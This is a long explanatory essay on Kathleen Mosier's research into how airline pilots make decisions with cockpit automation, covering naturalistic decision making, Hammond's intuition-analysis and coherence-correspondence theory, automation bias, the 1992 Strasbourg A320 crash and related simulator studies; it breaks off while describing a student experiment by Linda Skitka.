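# Kathleen Mosier on expertise, naturalistic decision making and automation

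## Background: expert intuition and the automated cockpit

Kathleen Mosier is a psychologist at San Francisco State University who studies how experts, mainly airline pilots, make decisions with automated systems. Her field is human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. She argues that fast pattern recognition serves experts well in the physical world but is not enough when their information comes from computers, because experts need to check electronic data against one another step by step.

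In a 1997 chapter on myths about expert decision making and automated decision aids, Mosier asked readers to imagine being a veteran captain taking off from San Francisco in a new two-engine airliner. The captain has heard that there are birds near the end of the runway. As the aircraft climbs, the fire handle for the left engine lights up briefly. The message "ENGINE FIRE" appears, and an electronic checklist automatically displays the steps for a fire in the left engine, which include shutting it down. But the engine readings show the left engine faltering for a few moments and recovering, while the right one deteriorates fast and is probably worse damaged. The electronic aids show nothing about the right engine. A captain who follows the checklist will have to return to the airport on one barely working engine.

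The case comes from a flight simulation in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which studied how such checklists affect pilots' decisions. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) uses the same recordings and describes the set-up in more detail. Twelve two-person airline crews flew the scenario at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, some with a paper checklist and some with an electronic one. The fire warning lasted nine seconds, with no other sign of fire, such as a very high temperature. The pilots heard another crew, which had just left a parallel runway, report a bird strike over the radio. Both of their own engines lost performance, the right one gave very little thrust, and they could hear a low vibration.

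The captain gets both the checklist and the engine readings through instruments, so choosing which to trust is not a choice between human and machine. The checklist supplies a conclusion, but to interpret the readings, the captain has to compare the two engines and know what a damaged one looks like.

### Naturalistic decision making

Mosier wrote the 1997 chapter for researchers in naturalistic decision making, who had good reasons to trust experienced captains. They study how experienced people make decisions in real settings, under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. The field took its name from a 1989 workshop in Dayton, Ohio, that the US Army Research Institute paid for. The armed forces had a pressing interest in the subject. Klein and Wright recall in *Macrocognition* (2016) that a year earlier the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew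 mistook it for an attacking fighter.

The workshop led to the field's founding book, *Decision Making in Action* (1993), by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues. In its opening chapter Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly complain that earlier research had put most of its energy into one moment, which they call the decision event: a person surveys a fixed set of options, weighs the consequences of each and picks the best. Real settings rarely look like that. Orasanu and Connolly list eight features that the older research tended to ignore:

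- problems that do not arrive in a neat form
- uncertain and changing conditions
- goals that shift or compete
- actions whose results feed into the next action
- time stress
- high stakes
- several people with a part in the decision
- the goals and rules of an organisation

A cockpit just after a bird strike has nearly all of them.

The psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model is the field's best-known account of what people do in such settings. Klein and his team interviewed fire commanders about emergencies they had recently handled. The commanders insisted that they had sized up the fire and acted, without "making choices" or weighing alternatives.

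In Klein's model, the commander first recognises the situation as one of a familiar type. He then knows which goals are achievable, which cues matter, what to expect next and what response is typical. He tests that response by imagining how it would play out in this particular building. If it works, he acts on it. If it nearly works, he adjusts it, and if it fails, he tries the next most typical response. He considers one option at a time and stops at the first that is good enough. When time is very short, he can skip the test and act on the first response his experience suggests.

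One of the fires shows how the model accounts for a mistake. A commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building, saw no smoke from the front, and then found through a basement window that the laundry chute was burning. He thought the fire in this vertical shaft had started recently, so he sent crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. Back at the front, he saw smoke coming from under the roof. His expectation had failed, so he reassessed the situation and concluded that the whole building was now in danger. He stopped the attack on the fire, ordered a search for the occupants and called for another unit. Everyone got out, though the building was lost. The occupants survived because the commander's first recognition, though wrong, included a prediction that he could see had failed.

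In Klein's first study, commanders with an average of 23 years' experience decided this way at 80 per cent of 156 decision points, some of them trivial. In a second study, which covered only the harder command decisions, experts did so 58 per cent of the time and novices 46 per cent. The share was 42 per cent for tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training and 60 per cent for design engineers under no time pressure. The coders counted a decision as analytical at any sign that the person had compared two options, so these figures may well be too low. Klein and Wright later put the share for firefighters at 80 to 90 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the second study. All such interviews are also limited because people may not know how they decided. Klein admits that he cannot rule out an unconscious comparison of options, though he puts the burden of proof on those who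 believe in one.

Even at the lower figures this was a striking result, because decision research had until then mostly documented people's errors. It had found, for instance, that expertise gave little advantage to clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and economic forecasters. Orasanu and Connolly attributed this to the tasks, which required experts to combine large amounts of data under great uncertainty, often without ever learning whether they had been right. Computers do that better. Experts do much better than novices at reading ambiguous cues in a field they know. For example, experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise a life-threatening infection in premature babies 24 to 48 hours before laboratory tests confirmed it.

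Laboratory researchers objected that the field lacked controlled methods. Klein and Wright answer that controlled experiments usually give students an unfamiliar task, which removes the ten or twenty years of experience on which the model depends. That is a fair defence of studying experts at work, but it does not settle how far their skill carries over when the work changes. Klein himself had set a limit in 1993. He wrote that recognition is more likely when the decision maker is experienced, time is short and conditions are unstable, while analysis seems to take over when the data are abstract and alphanumeric rather than perceptual. A fire commander can see and hear the fire, but a modern pilot works much of the time with numbers and labels on a screen.

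### Intuition, analysis and the continuum between them

To say what kind of thinking a screen calls for, Mosier borrowed from Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado who had also written a chapter for the founding book. Analysis, in Hammond's sense, is conscious, step-by-step judgment that can be logically defended. Intuition is fast judgment without conscious steps, and in experts it rests largely on recognising familiar patterns. Many writers had defined intuition only by what it is not. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, gave both kinds of thinking a list of positive properties:

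| Property | Intuition | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious control | low | high |
| Speed | fast | slow |
| Awareness of the process | low | high |
| Way of combining information | a weighted average | principles specific to the task |
| Errors | spread in a bell curve | few, but large |
| Confidence | in the answer, not the method | in the method, not the answer |

Hammond placed intuition and analysis at the ends of a continuum, with most everyday thinking somewhere in the middle, and rejected the idea that people must be in one state or the other. He called the middle, which mixes properties of both, "quasi-rationality", or common sense. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) apply this to pilots in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot may gauge the weather from the clouds ahead by intuition, switch to analysis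 to read a printed forecast, and use some of each to decide whether to go on or turn back. They also link intuition and analysis to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's better-known System 1 and System 2.

Hammond held that tasks, like ways of thinking, lie on a continuum, and that people tend to think in the way that matches the task. This half of his theory matters more for cockpits. A task encourages intuition when it presents many overlapping cues at once, to be judged by eye. It encourages analysis when a few cues arrive one after another as exact measurements and there is a known rule for combining them. People can still analyse an intuitive task if they have time, or guess at an analytical one if they are in a hurry.

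Hammond and colleagues tested the idea on highway engineers, who judged roads on three tasks, each in three forms of display. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the safety task: 21 engineers judged 40 highways from ten cues, such as lane width, shown as filmstrips, bar graphs or formulas. The engineers' thinking shifted with the task and its display. Intuitive and in-between thinking were often more accurate than analysis. Analysis occasionally produced large errors, but these explained only part of its lower accuracy. Accuracy also depended in part on how well an engineer's way of thinking fitted the task. The experiment supports an idea on which Mosier builds, that each kind of thinking suits certain tasks and that the way information is displayed can lead an expert to use the wrong kind.

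### Correspondence and coherence

Intuition and analysis are ways of reaching a judgment. Hammond also named two standards for evaluating one. The first, correspondence, is how accurately a judgment matches the state of the world. A pilot on approach who looks out of the window to judge the aircraft's height and distance from the runway is aiming for correspondence. The visual cues are fallible, since haze or darkness can mislead the pilot, and the judgment is accurate if the runway is where the pilot thought it was.

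Coherence is the logical consistency of a judgment and of the information it is based on. A pilot setting up the aircraft to land seeks coherence by checking that the autopilot modes, settings and displays agree with one another and with the stage of flight. The pilot does not use the view from the window for this check.

In laboratory research on judgment, coherence had usually meant following the laws of probability, and psychologists counted violations as errors. For automated settings, where pilots work mostly with exact data, Mosier and colleagues redefine coherence as using all the relevant information logically and consistently. This standard is looser and harder to measure, but it is closer to what a pilot can do in flight.

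The distinction between analysis and intuition is separate from the distinction between coherence and correspondence. A novice pilot may use analysis to achieve correspondence, by calculating when to begin the descent, while an experienced one looks out and sees that the moment is right. Coherence and correspondence also do not guarantee each other. Even if every setting agrees, a landing is still a disaster if a truck has stalled on the runway. After the bird strike, the captain first faces a problem of coherence, because the fire warning is for the left engine, but the left engine is recovering and the right one is failing. A captain who notices this inconsistency has a reason to distrust the checklist before knowing what is wrong with either engine.

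### From the window to the screen

Early flying depended almost entirely on correspondence. Aircraft were unstable and needed constant correction by hand, and pilots judged height, distance and weather by eye and by the feel of the machine. They avoided cloud and total darkness, where their senses could fail them. American airmail pilots often followed railway tracks, and mail planes had one landing light slanted downward to make the tracks easier to follow at night.

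The demand for flight in all weathers brought more and more information into the cockpit. When pilots cannot see the ground, their eyes and inner ear can give conflicting signals about which way is up, and they resolve the conflict by using the artificial horizon, an instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude. Other instruments showed altitude and airspeed, warning systems detected problems, and autopilots took over part of the physical work. Later, in the glass cockpit, computer screens replaced most of the separate dials. In an aircraft such as the Boeing 777, pilots enter a route into the flight computer and can fly between airports with little or no view outside. The screens show the aircraft's exact position, and colour radar shows storms. In 1994, Segal compared the new cockpit to a rack of screens and keyboards and repeated an earlier warning that devices were being introduced faster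 than designers and pilots could work out a strategy for using them.

Mosier calls the automated cockpit a hybrid ecology because pilots still respond to the view from the window and to physical cues such as smoke, noise and stalled trucks, but now spend much of their time reading and comparing data. The automation supplies a conclusion with some of those data. Automation bias means using an automated cue as a substitute for looking for and weighing other information. A captain who followed the checklist and shut down the left engine without comparing the two engines' readings would be showing automation bias.

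### Mosier's work in order

According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Fellow Profile*, Mosier entered the field through an internship at NASA's Ames Research Center, where she became a senior research scientist before moving to San Francisco State. She and a collaborator coined the term "automation bias", and she was president of the society in 2009–2010. IETI's short biography, *Prof. Dr. Kathleen Mosier*, lists a doctorate in industrial and organisational psychology from the University of California, Berkeley. She is now an emeritus professor and runs TeamScape, a company that studies teams in aerospace.

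Mosier's 1997 chapter appeared in a collection on naturalistic decision making, and she addressed the field as a member of it. She drew on its literature and on interviews with pilots and instructors who worked with glass cockpits. She returned to the theme at the field's 2005 conference, and *Myths of 'Naturalistic' Decision Making in Aviation* (Mosier, 2007) summarised a later version of that talk. The full argument followed in a 2008 chapter on the myths and realities of technology and "naturalistic" decision making, and in a 2009 journal article that sets it out in Hammond's terms of coherence and correspondence. In 2010 she published a broad review of research on judgment and decision making with Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They have since worked together on the 2012 report for the Federal Aviation Administration and a 2017 report for NASA about decision support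 tools.

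## The theoretical argument: why expert intuition is not enough

In her 2008 chapter, Mosier set out to debunk five myths about expert decision making in high-technology settings. Three concern the kind of thinking these settings require, and two how far systems can support it. She argues that the technology changes every part of experts' thinking, including how they make sense of a situation, coordinate data and deal with ambiguity. She therefore objects to treating a computerized cockpit as the same sort of setting as the scene of a fire.

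A year earlier, Mosier had named three beliefs that she thought persisted in aviation research:

- expert intuition is sufficient in the automated cockpit
- analysis has no place in expert decisions when conditions change fast
- "intuitive" displays can remove the need for analysis

An airline that held these beliefs would train its pilots mainly to recognise situations, and a manufacturer that held them would design screens for pilots to read at a glance.

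### From accurate data to consistent data

In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) begins her case against these beliefs with the difference between physical cues and electronic data. Physical cues are fallible, so a pilot has to weigh several of them together. Electronic data are far more dependable, because engineers have removed most of the uncertainty before a number reaches the screen. Mosier puts the "ecological validity" of cockpit data (how closely they track the things they stand for) at close to 100 per cent, provided that all the relevant indicators are consistent with one another.

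The rest of her argument depends on that proviso. An accurate instrument can still mislead, because the same digits can stand for different quantities in different modes. The systems are also opaque, because they process readings before displaying them, keep some data in layers below the main screen and omit whatever the designers judged unnecessary. A pilot may see a simple display while many functions interact behind it. When the aircraft then does something the crew did not expect, researchers call this an "automation surprise".

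The final goal is still correspondence, since the aircraft has to be where the pilot thinks it is. But a pilot in cloud cannot compare the altitude display with the ground, and can only compare the displays with one another and with what the stage of flight requires. Mosier concludes that pilots now achieve accuracy in the physical world mainly through consistency among the electronic data. When they cannot confirm accuracy directly, they have to rely on that consistency instead.

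In her view, checking consistency takes analysis. The pilot has to find the relevant data, work out what each item means in the current mode, compare it with the expected value and investigate any discrepancy. Judging by eye leaves more room for error, because a slightly steeper descent looks slightly steeper. Electronic settings do not change gradually, and pressing one button can change what a number means.

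Yet designers have preferred pictures since the early days of complex instruments. The artificial horizon shows a pair of wings instead of the angle of bank in degrees, and collision warnings use shapes that change colour. Mosier grants that such displays help pilots spot some abnormal states quickly. She worries that a simple picture leads pilots to assume they can manage the system behind it by intuition too. The researcher David Woods had described automated systems as "apparent simplicity, real complexity", which Mosier adapts to "apparent intuitiveness, real analysis".

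She also writes that many, if not most, errors of judgment in electronic cockpits come from failing to notice that something does not fit. She cites accidents as examples but gives no count.

### The Strasbourg accident

Her main example is a crash near Strasbourg, France, on the night of 20 January 1992. An Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain on its approach, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, explains why the crew were busy. They had planned an instrument approach to one end of the runway and a visual landing from the other. The controller warned them of a delay, so they accepted a different approach when already close to the airport. The captain noted that the new approach required a descent path of 3.3 degrees.

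A320 pilots could set a descent on the autopilot either as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in hundreds of feet a minute. They used the same control and small window for both, and switched between modes with a button. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". A label near the digits and the pilots' main flight display both showed the active mode.

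The table below compares the two settings. The last three rows are illustrative calculations that assume a steady ground speed of 145 knots, or about 14,700 feet a minute. Multiplying that speed by the tangent of 3.3 degrees (0.0577) gives a descent rate of about 850 feet a minute.

| | Angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in the window | -3.3 | -33 |
| Meaning | 3.3 degrees down | 3,300 feet a minute down |
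| Rate of descent | about 850 feet a minute | 3,300 feet a minute |
| Slope | 3.3 degrees | about 12.7 degrees |
| Height lost in 45 seconds | about 640 feet | about 2,500 feet |

The aircraft started down from 5,000 feet and hit the mountain about 45 seconds later at 2,620 feet, close to the altitude that vertical speed mode would have produced. On the planned path, it would still have been above 4,300 feet.

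Mosier treats the accident as a case of mode error, but the Commission of Investigation wrote in *Direct Causes of the Accident*, a chapter of the official French report, that it could not establish the reason for the steep descent with certainty. The investigators thought it quite probable that the crew had misunderstood the mode or set the wrong value, and very improbable that the control unit had failed.

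The investigators were surer that neither pilot then corrected a rate of descent four times the normal one, an abnormal nose-down attitude and a rising speed. They gave several reasons. The change of plan had suddenly increased the crew's workload, and both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They communicated little and omitted many of the required call-outs. The display was poor at alerting a crew to a wrong setting. Air Inter had also not fitted its A320s with a system that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

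The crew also omitted the checks of height against distance that this kind of approach requires. The pilot reads the distance to a radio beacon, looks up the correct height for that distance and compares it with the altimeter. Comparing the instruments only with one another might have revealed nothing. If the crew had selected vertical speed mode, the mode label, the "-33", the rate of descent and the nose-down attitude all agreed with one another, but not with the 3.3-degree path that the captain had briefed. Mosier's idea of coherence covers both the height check and this mismatch, because it requires the data to fit what should be happening at that stage of the flight.

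The accident is weaker evidence against intuition. The artificial horizon shows a steep nose-down attitude as a picture that a trained pilot can read at a glance, so a pilot who had looked at it might have recognised the trouble without analysis. According to the Commission of Investigation, both pilots had stopped monitoring the vertical path. That is a failure of attention, whether they were thinking intuitively or analytically.

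### Large errors and false coherence

Hammond argued that errors of analysis are few but can be large, and Mosier applies this point to cockpits. A pilot who reads a height from a screen will be exactly right nearly every time, but a wrong digit or a wrong mode can make the reading wildly wrong. She calls analysis fragile for this reason, so the precision she wants from pilots also carries a risk.

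The Strasbourg crash shows how large such an error can be, but it is an odd example of an error of analysis. If the pilots glanced at the digits and never checked the mode, they were not analysing. The mistake was large because of how the autopilot coded descents, and a pilot who had reasoned carefully but pressed the wrong button would have made an equally large one. The size of an error may therefore depend as much on the equipment as on the kind of thinking.

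Experience does not always protect pilots from such mistakes. Mosier uses the term "false coherence" for the tendency of experienced pilots to see the consistent picture they expect instead of what is there. A pilot who has flown hundreds of normal approaches knows how the screens look when all is well. If a setting looks nearly right, the pilot may take it for the familiar one and not examine it. Mosier cites her own simulator studies, in which pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared.

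A well-known puzzle shows how easily people miss a mistake they could find in seconds. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that about half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT get it wrong, as do about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones.

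Kahneman and Klein also point out that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together rather than on how good it is. This complicates Mosier's advice that pilots look for consistency. Two screens that draw on the same faulty sensor will agree, and their agreement may reassure a pilot. Mosier answers that a feeling of consistency is not enough. Pilots also have to use all the relevant data and know how the systems work and which of them are linked.

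### What Mosier leaves to intuition

Mosier wants pilots to keep using intuition. In the 2008 chapter, she accepted that expertise in a hybrid ecology includes the intuitive know-how that researchers had found in firefighters and nurses. In 2009 she added that pilots need both skill at reading the physical world and skill at checking data. Smoke or a strange noise can help a pilot diagnose a fault in an electronic system. On a landing, a pilot may check the mode and settings analytically and then look out of the window to see whether everything "looks right". Sometimes one pilot looks outside while the other monitors the instruments.

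Intuition may become critical when the systems fail. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulics, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. By Mosier's account, the systems no longer formed a coherent whole, and the crew had to manage the aircraft by intuitive judgment of physical cues. Her case for analysis therefore applies when the equipment is working. Pilots have to maintain their intuitive judgment, though they may seldom need it on ordinary flights, and know when to switch between intuition and analysis. Mosier lists the timing of that switch among the open research questions.

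### Can pilots learn to recognise electronic patterns?

Kahneman built his career on studying the errors of intuition, and Klein on studying its successes. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but found that they mostly agreed. They conclude that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Experienced nurses and fire commanders can meet both conditions, but stock traders cannot, because public information offers almost no valid cues to the future price of a particular stock.

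Both conditions could be met at a computer screen. Chess is artificial, exact and governed by rules, yet masters can see a good move almost at once. By one estimate they know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. A cockpit is also highly regular, so pilots with enough practice might learn to see at a glance that a set of readings is wrong. If so, Mosier goes too far when she calls intuition ineffective in the electronic world.

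Mosier can answer part of this objection. A chess player sees the whole board, whereas a pilot sees only what the designers chose to display. The digits "-33" are a valid cue only in combination with the mode. Practice may also mislead pilots, because dangerous inconsistencies are rare. A pilot who skips a check will usually land safely and may conclude that the check was unnecessary. Kahneman and Klein discuss what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked" environments, where people tend to learn wrong intuitions. They do not apply the term to cockpits, but it seems to fit this case.

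The Strasbourg crew had little experience on the A320. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992* (1993), the captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 on the A320, and the co-pilot 3,615 hours, but only 61 on the A320. Both knew the route well from flying other types of aircraft. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. An auditor, for instance, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The accident is therefore poor evidence about what pilots with thousands of hours on the A320 can do by intuition. Even this captain had caught a similar problem seven weeks earlier, when he overrode the autopilot of another A320 that had begun to descend at 5,000 feet a minute.

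Mosier's theory cannot establish that experienced pilots still need to analyse every display. The patterns they recognise can include a mode label as well as a number, so they might find a wrong combination jarring. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to sense that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. Intuition may therefore prompt a pilot to start analysing. But Kahneman and Klein also warn that people cannot reliably tell which of their intuitions come from skill, which supports Mosier's view that pilots should check even when they feel sure.

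Kahneman and Klein also find that algorithms can outperform people in very predictable settings, as with automatic transport systems at airports, because people's attention occasionally lapses. This raises a problem for Mosier's remedy, since a pilot who has to keep comparing indicators on every flight will have lapses too. A computer might do some of the checking better, but somebody would still have to supervise it, and Kahneman and Klein cite Mosier's work on automation bias as evidence that people do this badly.

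### Can a display make inconsistency visible?

Well before Mosier's 2009 paper, human factors researchers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen had proposed a different response to opaque systems. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, they start from a problem that Mosier also describes, which is that people doing complex technical work cannot directly see the properties that matter for their goals. Their solution is an interface that makes those properties visible.

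For example, the flow into a water tank, minus the flow out, should equal the change in the amount of water. A control panel could show the three values as separate numbers, and the operator would have to do the sum. A better graphic could combine them in one shape that becomes lopsided when the tank leaks, so the operator would see the inconsistency without calculating anything.

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological interface design*, build on a distinction between three levels of control. At the skill level, people act smoothly and automatically; at the rule level, a familiar sign prompts a learned response; and at the knowledge level, people reason from their understanding of how the system works. A good interface supports all three levels without forcing people to work at a higher one than the task requires. By this standard, a display is bad if it makes a pilot calculate something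 a graphic could have shown.

At Strasbourg, a side view showing the planned path, the actual path and the mountain might have made the danger obvious, since a slope of nearly 13 degrees looks much steeper than one of 3.3. The change that followed the accident was simpler. The FAA notes that the window now shows a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300", so pilots can see the difference between the two settings. This makes the error easier to notice without requiring more analysis.

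Mosier could reply that a graphic shows only the relations its designers thought to include, so a pilot who faces an unforeseen fault still has to reason from the data. Vicente and Rasmussen allow for this, because they want interfaces to support reasoning as well as quick perception. Also, the pictures Mosier criticises hide how a system works, which is what Vicente and Rasmussen want pictures to show.

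Mosier has no good answer to the possibility that pilots could check consistency by eye. She accepts that people can use intuition, analysis or a mixture of the two to achieve coherence, and Hammond's highway engineers were often more accurate when they did not rely on analysis. A pilot who sees from a graphic that two readings conflict has detected a failure of coherence largely through perception. Her argument is therefore strongest for displays that hide the data a pilot needs, and only experiments can establish how much analysis pilots would need with better displays.

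## The evidence: experiments, incident reports, ratings and accidents

The bird-strike simulation, an early experiment on displays, gave crews the same emergency with different checklists. In a companion paper that appears to describe the same flights, Degani and Palmer (1991) compare three versions: a paper checklist, an electronic one that required pilots to acknowledge each completed item by hand, and an electronic one that marked completed items automatically.

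Three quarters of the crews with an electronic checklist shut down the left engine, the healthier of the two, compared with a quarter of the crews with a paper one. Only twelve crews took part. If the researchers divided them evenly, four crews had paper checklists, and one of those four shut down the left engine. The result suggests that the form of a checklist can change a decision, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

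The study also compared crews who carried out the steps from memory with crews who read them from the checklist. Mosier and colleagues concluded that memorised steps discourage pilots from gathering information, as do checklists that encourage them to rely on the checklist's description of the system instead of the system itself. A pilot following a well-learned drill can therefore skip the engine readings even when no computer is involved.

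### Remembering a fire that was not there

In a later experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put glass-cockpit pilots through simulated flights that gave them chances to make two kinds of error. Pilots make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation has not announced it, and a commission error when they follow an automated instruction or warning without checking it or despite contradictory information. One event was an engine-fire warning that the other indicators did not support.

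According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots had said that a fire alert alone would not justify shutting down an engine, yet virtually all of them shut the engine down after an alert. They often justified the decision by recalling several other signs of fire, none of which had appeared.

The pilots may have misread the screens at the time because they expected a fire warning to come with other signs, which is what Mosier means by false coherence. Or they may have acted on the warning alone and falsely remembered the other signs later, when someone asked them to explain themselves. In that case, their error in the cockpit was failing to check the screens. A questionnaire or interview after the flight cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a recording of where the pilots looked might.

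The finding is also a problem for naturalistic decision making research, because Klein's model rests on fire commanders' recollections. If professional pilots can recall warning signs that never appeared, commanders may also recall cues they did not use. This is a reason to want records made during the event, though it does not refute Klein's model.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make pilots more careful by holding some of them accountable for their performance, but this did not significantly change how they performed. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

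Mosier later cited this as a sign that accountability encourages analysis. The evidence is weak, because the researchers found the link only after the planned comparison had failed, and they had not randomly assigned pilots to feel responsible. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. The experiment gives no reason to think that an airline could make pilots as careful by telling them it will hold them accountable.

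### Diagnosis under time pressure

The most direct test of Mosier's claim that pilots need to search through their data came almost a decade later. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007) gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios. The pilots called up information about each scenario until they could give a diagnosis and a decision, so the researchers could measure how much information each pilot looked at and whether the diagnosis was right.

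When the data conflicted, pilots generally took longer, looked at more information and rechecked what they had already seen, as Mosier would want. But under time pressure they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. These effects were worse when the data conflicted, which is when pilots most needed to search carefully.

This is probably Mosier's best evidence against the belief that expert intuition is enough. Recognition is supposed to serve experts well under time pressure. If these pilots could have recognised each fault from the first few readings, a shorter search should have made them only slightly less accurate.

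The design may have favoured her view, though. The researchers chose problems that required several pieces of information, which pilots had to request. In a real cockpit, a pilot can glance across a whole panel, hear the engines and feel the aircraft move. Experts who rely on such patterns had less to work with in the study. The study also did not compare intuition with analysis. It showed that pilots who were short of time gathered less information and made more mistakes, as one would expect in almost any diagnostic task.

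Pilots' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and those who had looked at more information were less confident. Perhaps confident pilots stopped searching early, or perhaps a longer search turned up reasons for doubt. Either way, pilots' confidence did not show whether they had searched enough. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence seems to hold for professional pilots working in their own field.

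The researchers varied whether the first piece of information came from an automated system or from another source. Contrary to their expectations, this made no difference to anything they measured. If pilots defer to automation as such, they would be expected to search less after an automated first clue. A possible explanation is that these pilots only had to diagnose the problem, while the pilots in the 1998 study were also flying. Automation bias may have more to do with saving effort when busy than with any special respect for computers. Mosier and colleagues did not test this explanation, and one null result does not rule out a small effect.

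### What pilots report and what they predict

Laboratory tasks do not establish how pilots think on real flights, so Jacobson and Mosier (2004) examined reports that pilots had written about incidents. The strategies pilots mentioned varied with the problem. When they met other traffic in good visibility, they tended to react intuitively to patterns of physical cues, but when equipment malfunctioned, they were more likely to check indicators against one another before diagnosing the problem.

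This fits Hammond's idea that people tend to think in the way that matches the task. It also makes the pilots look better than the simulator studies do, since many of them seem to have switched to analysis without prompting. But the difference in strategy could also come from the time available. A pilot who sees another aircraft close by may have only seconds to turn, while a faulty pump may leave time to compare readings. These are again pilots' own accounts, written after the event, with the same risk of false memory. Some pilots may report having cross-checked the instruments because they believe a competent pilot would have.

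In a 2013 study by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, *Automation, Task, and Context Features*, pilots read descriptions of crews using automation, rated how demanding each situation would be and predicted what the crew would do. The researchers systematically varied the automation, the task and the circumstances. The design of the automation affected the pilots' expectations of workload, how the crew would manage its tasks and how likely errors were. Its effect on the crew's expected situation awareness seemed to depend on the task. Unexpected tasks affected more of the ratings than operational stressors did.

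The method allows researchers to compare many designs cheaply and without waiting for something to go wrong. However, it measures opinion. Pilots whose confidence in their own diagnoses is unrelated to their accuracy may not be good at predicting how other crews will perform. They may also underrate the stressors, given how much time pressure hurt performance in the 2007 study. The ratings are most useful for choosing which changes to test in a simulator. They also support one modest conclusion of the study, that a technically small change to an automated system can matter a good deal to its users.

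### When the systems stop making sense

Mosier takes her examples of crews who lost a usable electronic picture from accidents. In July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, lost its hydraulics, and the crew steered by varying the thrust of the two engines that still worked. They crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and more than 180 of the 296 people on board survived.

Mosier counts this as intuition, and the crew did have to respond to the motion of the aircraft. But they could not have recognised the situation from long practice, so it does not fit Klein's account of expert intuition very well. They had to discover how the aircraft responded to each change of thrust, which may have taken a good deal of conscious reasoning. The case shows that pilots need to be able to fly without the systems, but it is less clear whether intuition or conscious reasoning saved this crew.

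The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had the opposite problem on 4 November 2010, when their systems gave them too much to do. An engine of their Airbus A380 broke apart as they climbed out of Singapore, and the debris damaged much of the aircraft. Over more than 90 minutes, the central monitoring system displayed alerts about the hydraulics, electrical supply, brakes, fuel, two of the other three engines and much else. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe how the crew worked through the actions these alerts called for. The system often directed them to repeat actions they had already done, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance.

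The crew told investigators that they eventually stopped following the list and asked which systems still worked. Mosier and colleagues say this change made a successful emergency landing possible. The monitoring system could report each fault and propose a response, but it could not adapt those responses to the condition of the whole aircraft.

The United crew had to fall back on the feel of the aircraft, but the Qantas pilots took stock of their aircraft's equipment, which is closer to analysis than to intuition. The Qantas pilots gave up the automated sequence of actions but still needed electronic data to find out what they had left. Their case supports Mosier's demand that pilots put the data together for themselves. It also shows that working step by step can delay an overall understanding, since the crew spent a long time conscientiously carrying out steps before they began to build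 a picture of the whole.

Setting a checklist aside is sometimes a mistake. On American Airlines Flight 1400 in 2007, a stuck valve caused an engine fire soon after take-off from St Louis. A cockpit light had indicated the valve's condition, but the pilots were unsure what it meant and did not consult the relevant checklist. After the fire alert sounded, they interrupted the engine fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were returning. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that delaying essential steps, including cutting off the engine's fuel, helped cause the failures that followed. It is easy to see in hindsight that the American crew should have finished their checklist and that the Qantas crew did well to abandon a list of actions, but crews have to decide during the flight, before they know the outcome.

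Accidents like these are good evidence of what can happen, but they cannot establish how often intuition or analysis fails, because nobody investigates the thousands of flights on which a crew made the same choice and landed normally.

### Is expertise the problem?

Mosier's studies used professional pilots, which was the right choice for a theory about experts. But the studies did not give novices the same tasks, so they cannot show whether pilots made these errors because of their expertise, despite it, or for unrelated reasons. Experiments with students help narrow down the explanation.

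The psychologist Linda Skitka, Mosier's main collaborator on automation bias, ran an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that they performed a simple computer task modelled on flying. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed buttons when a gauge reached its red zone or their symbol passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. Over eight sessions the students faced 100 events. The aid gave no instruction for six of them and a wrong one for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but the other instruments were always accurate.

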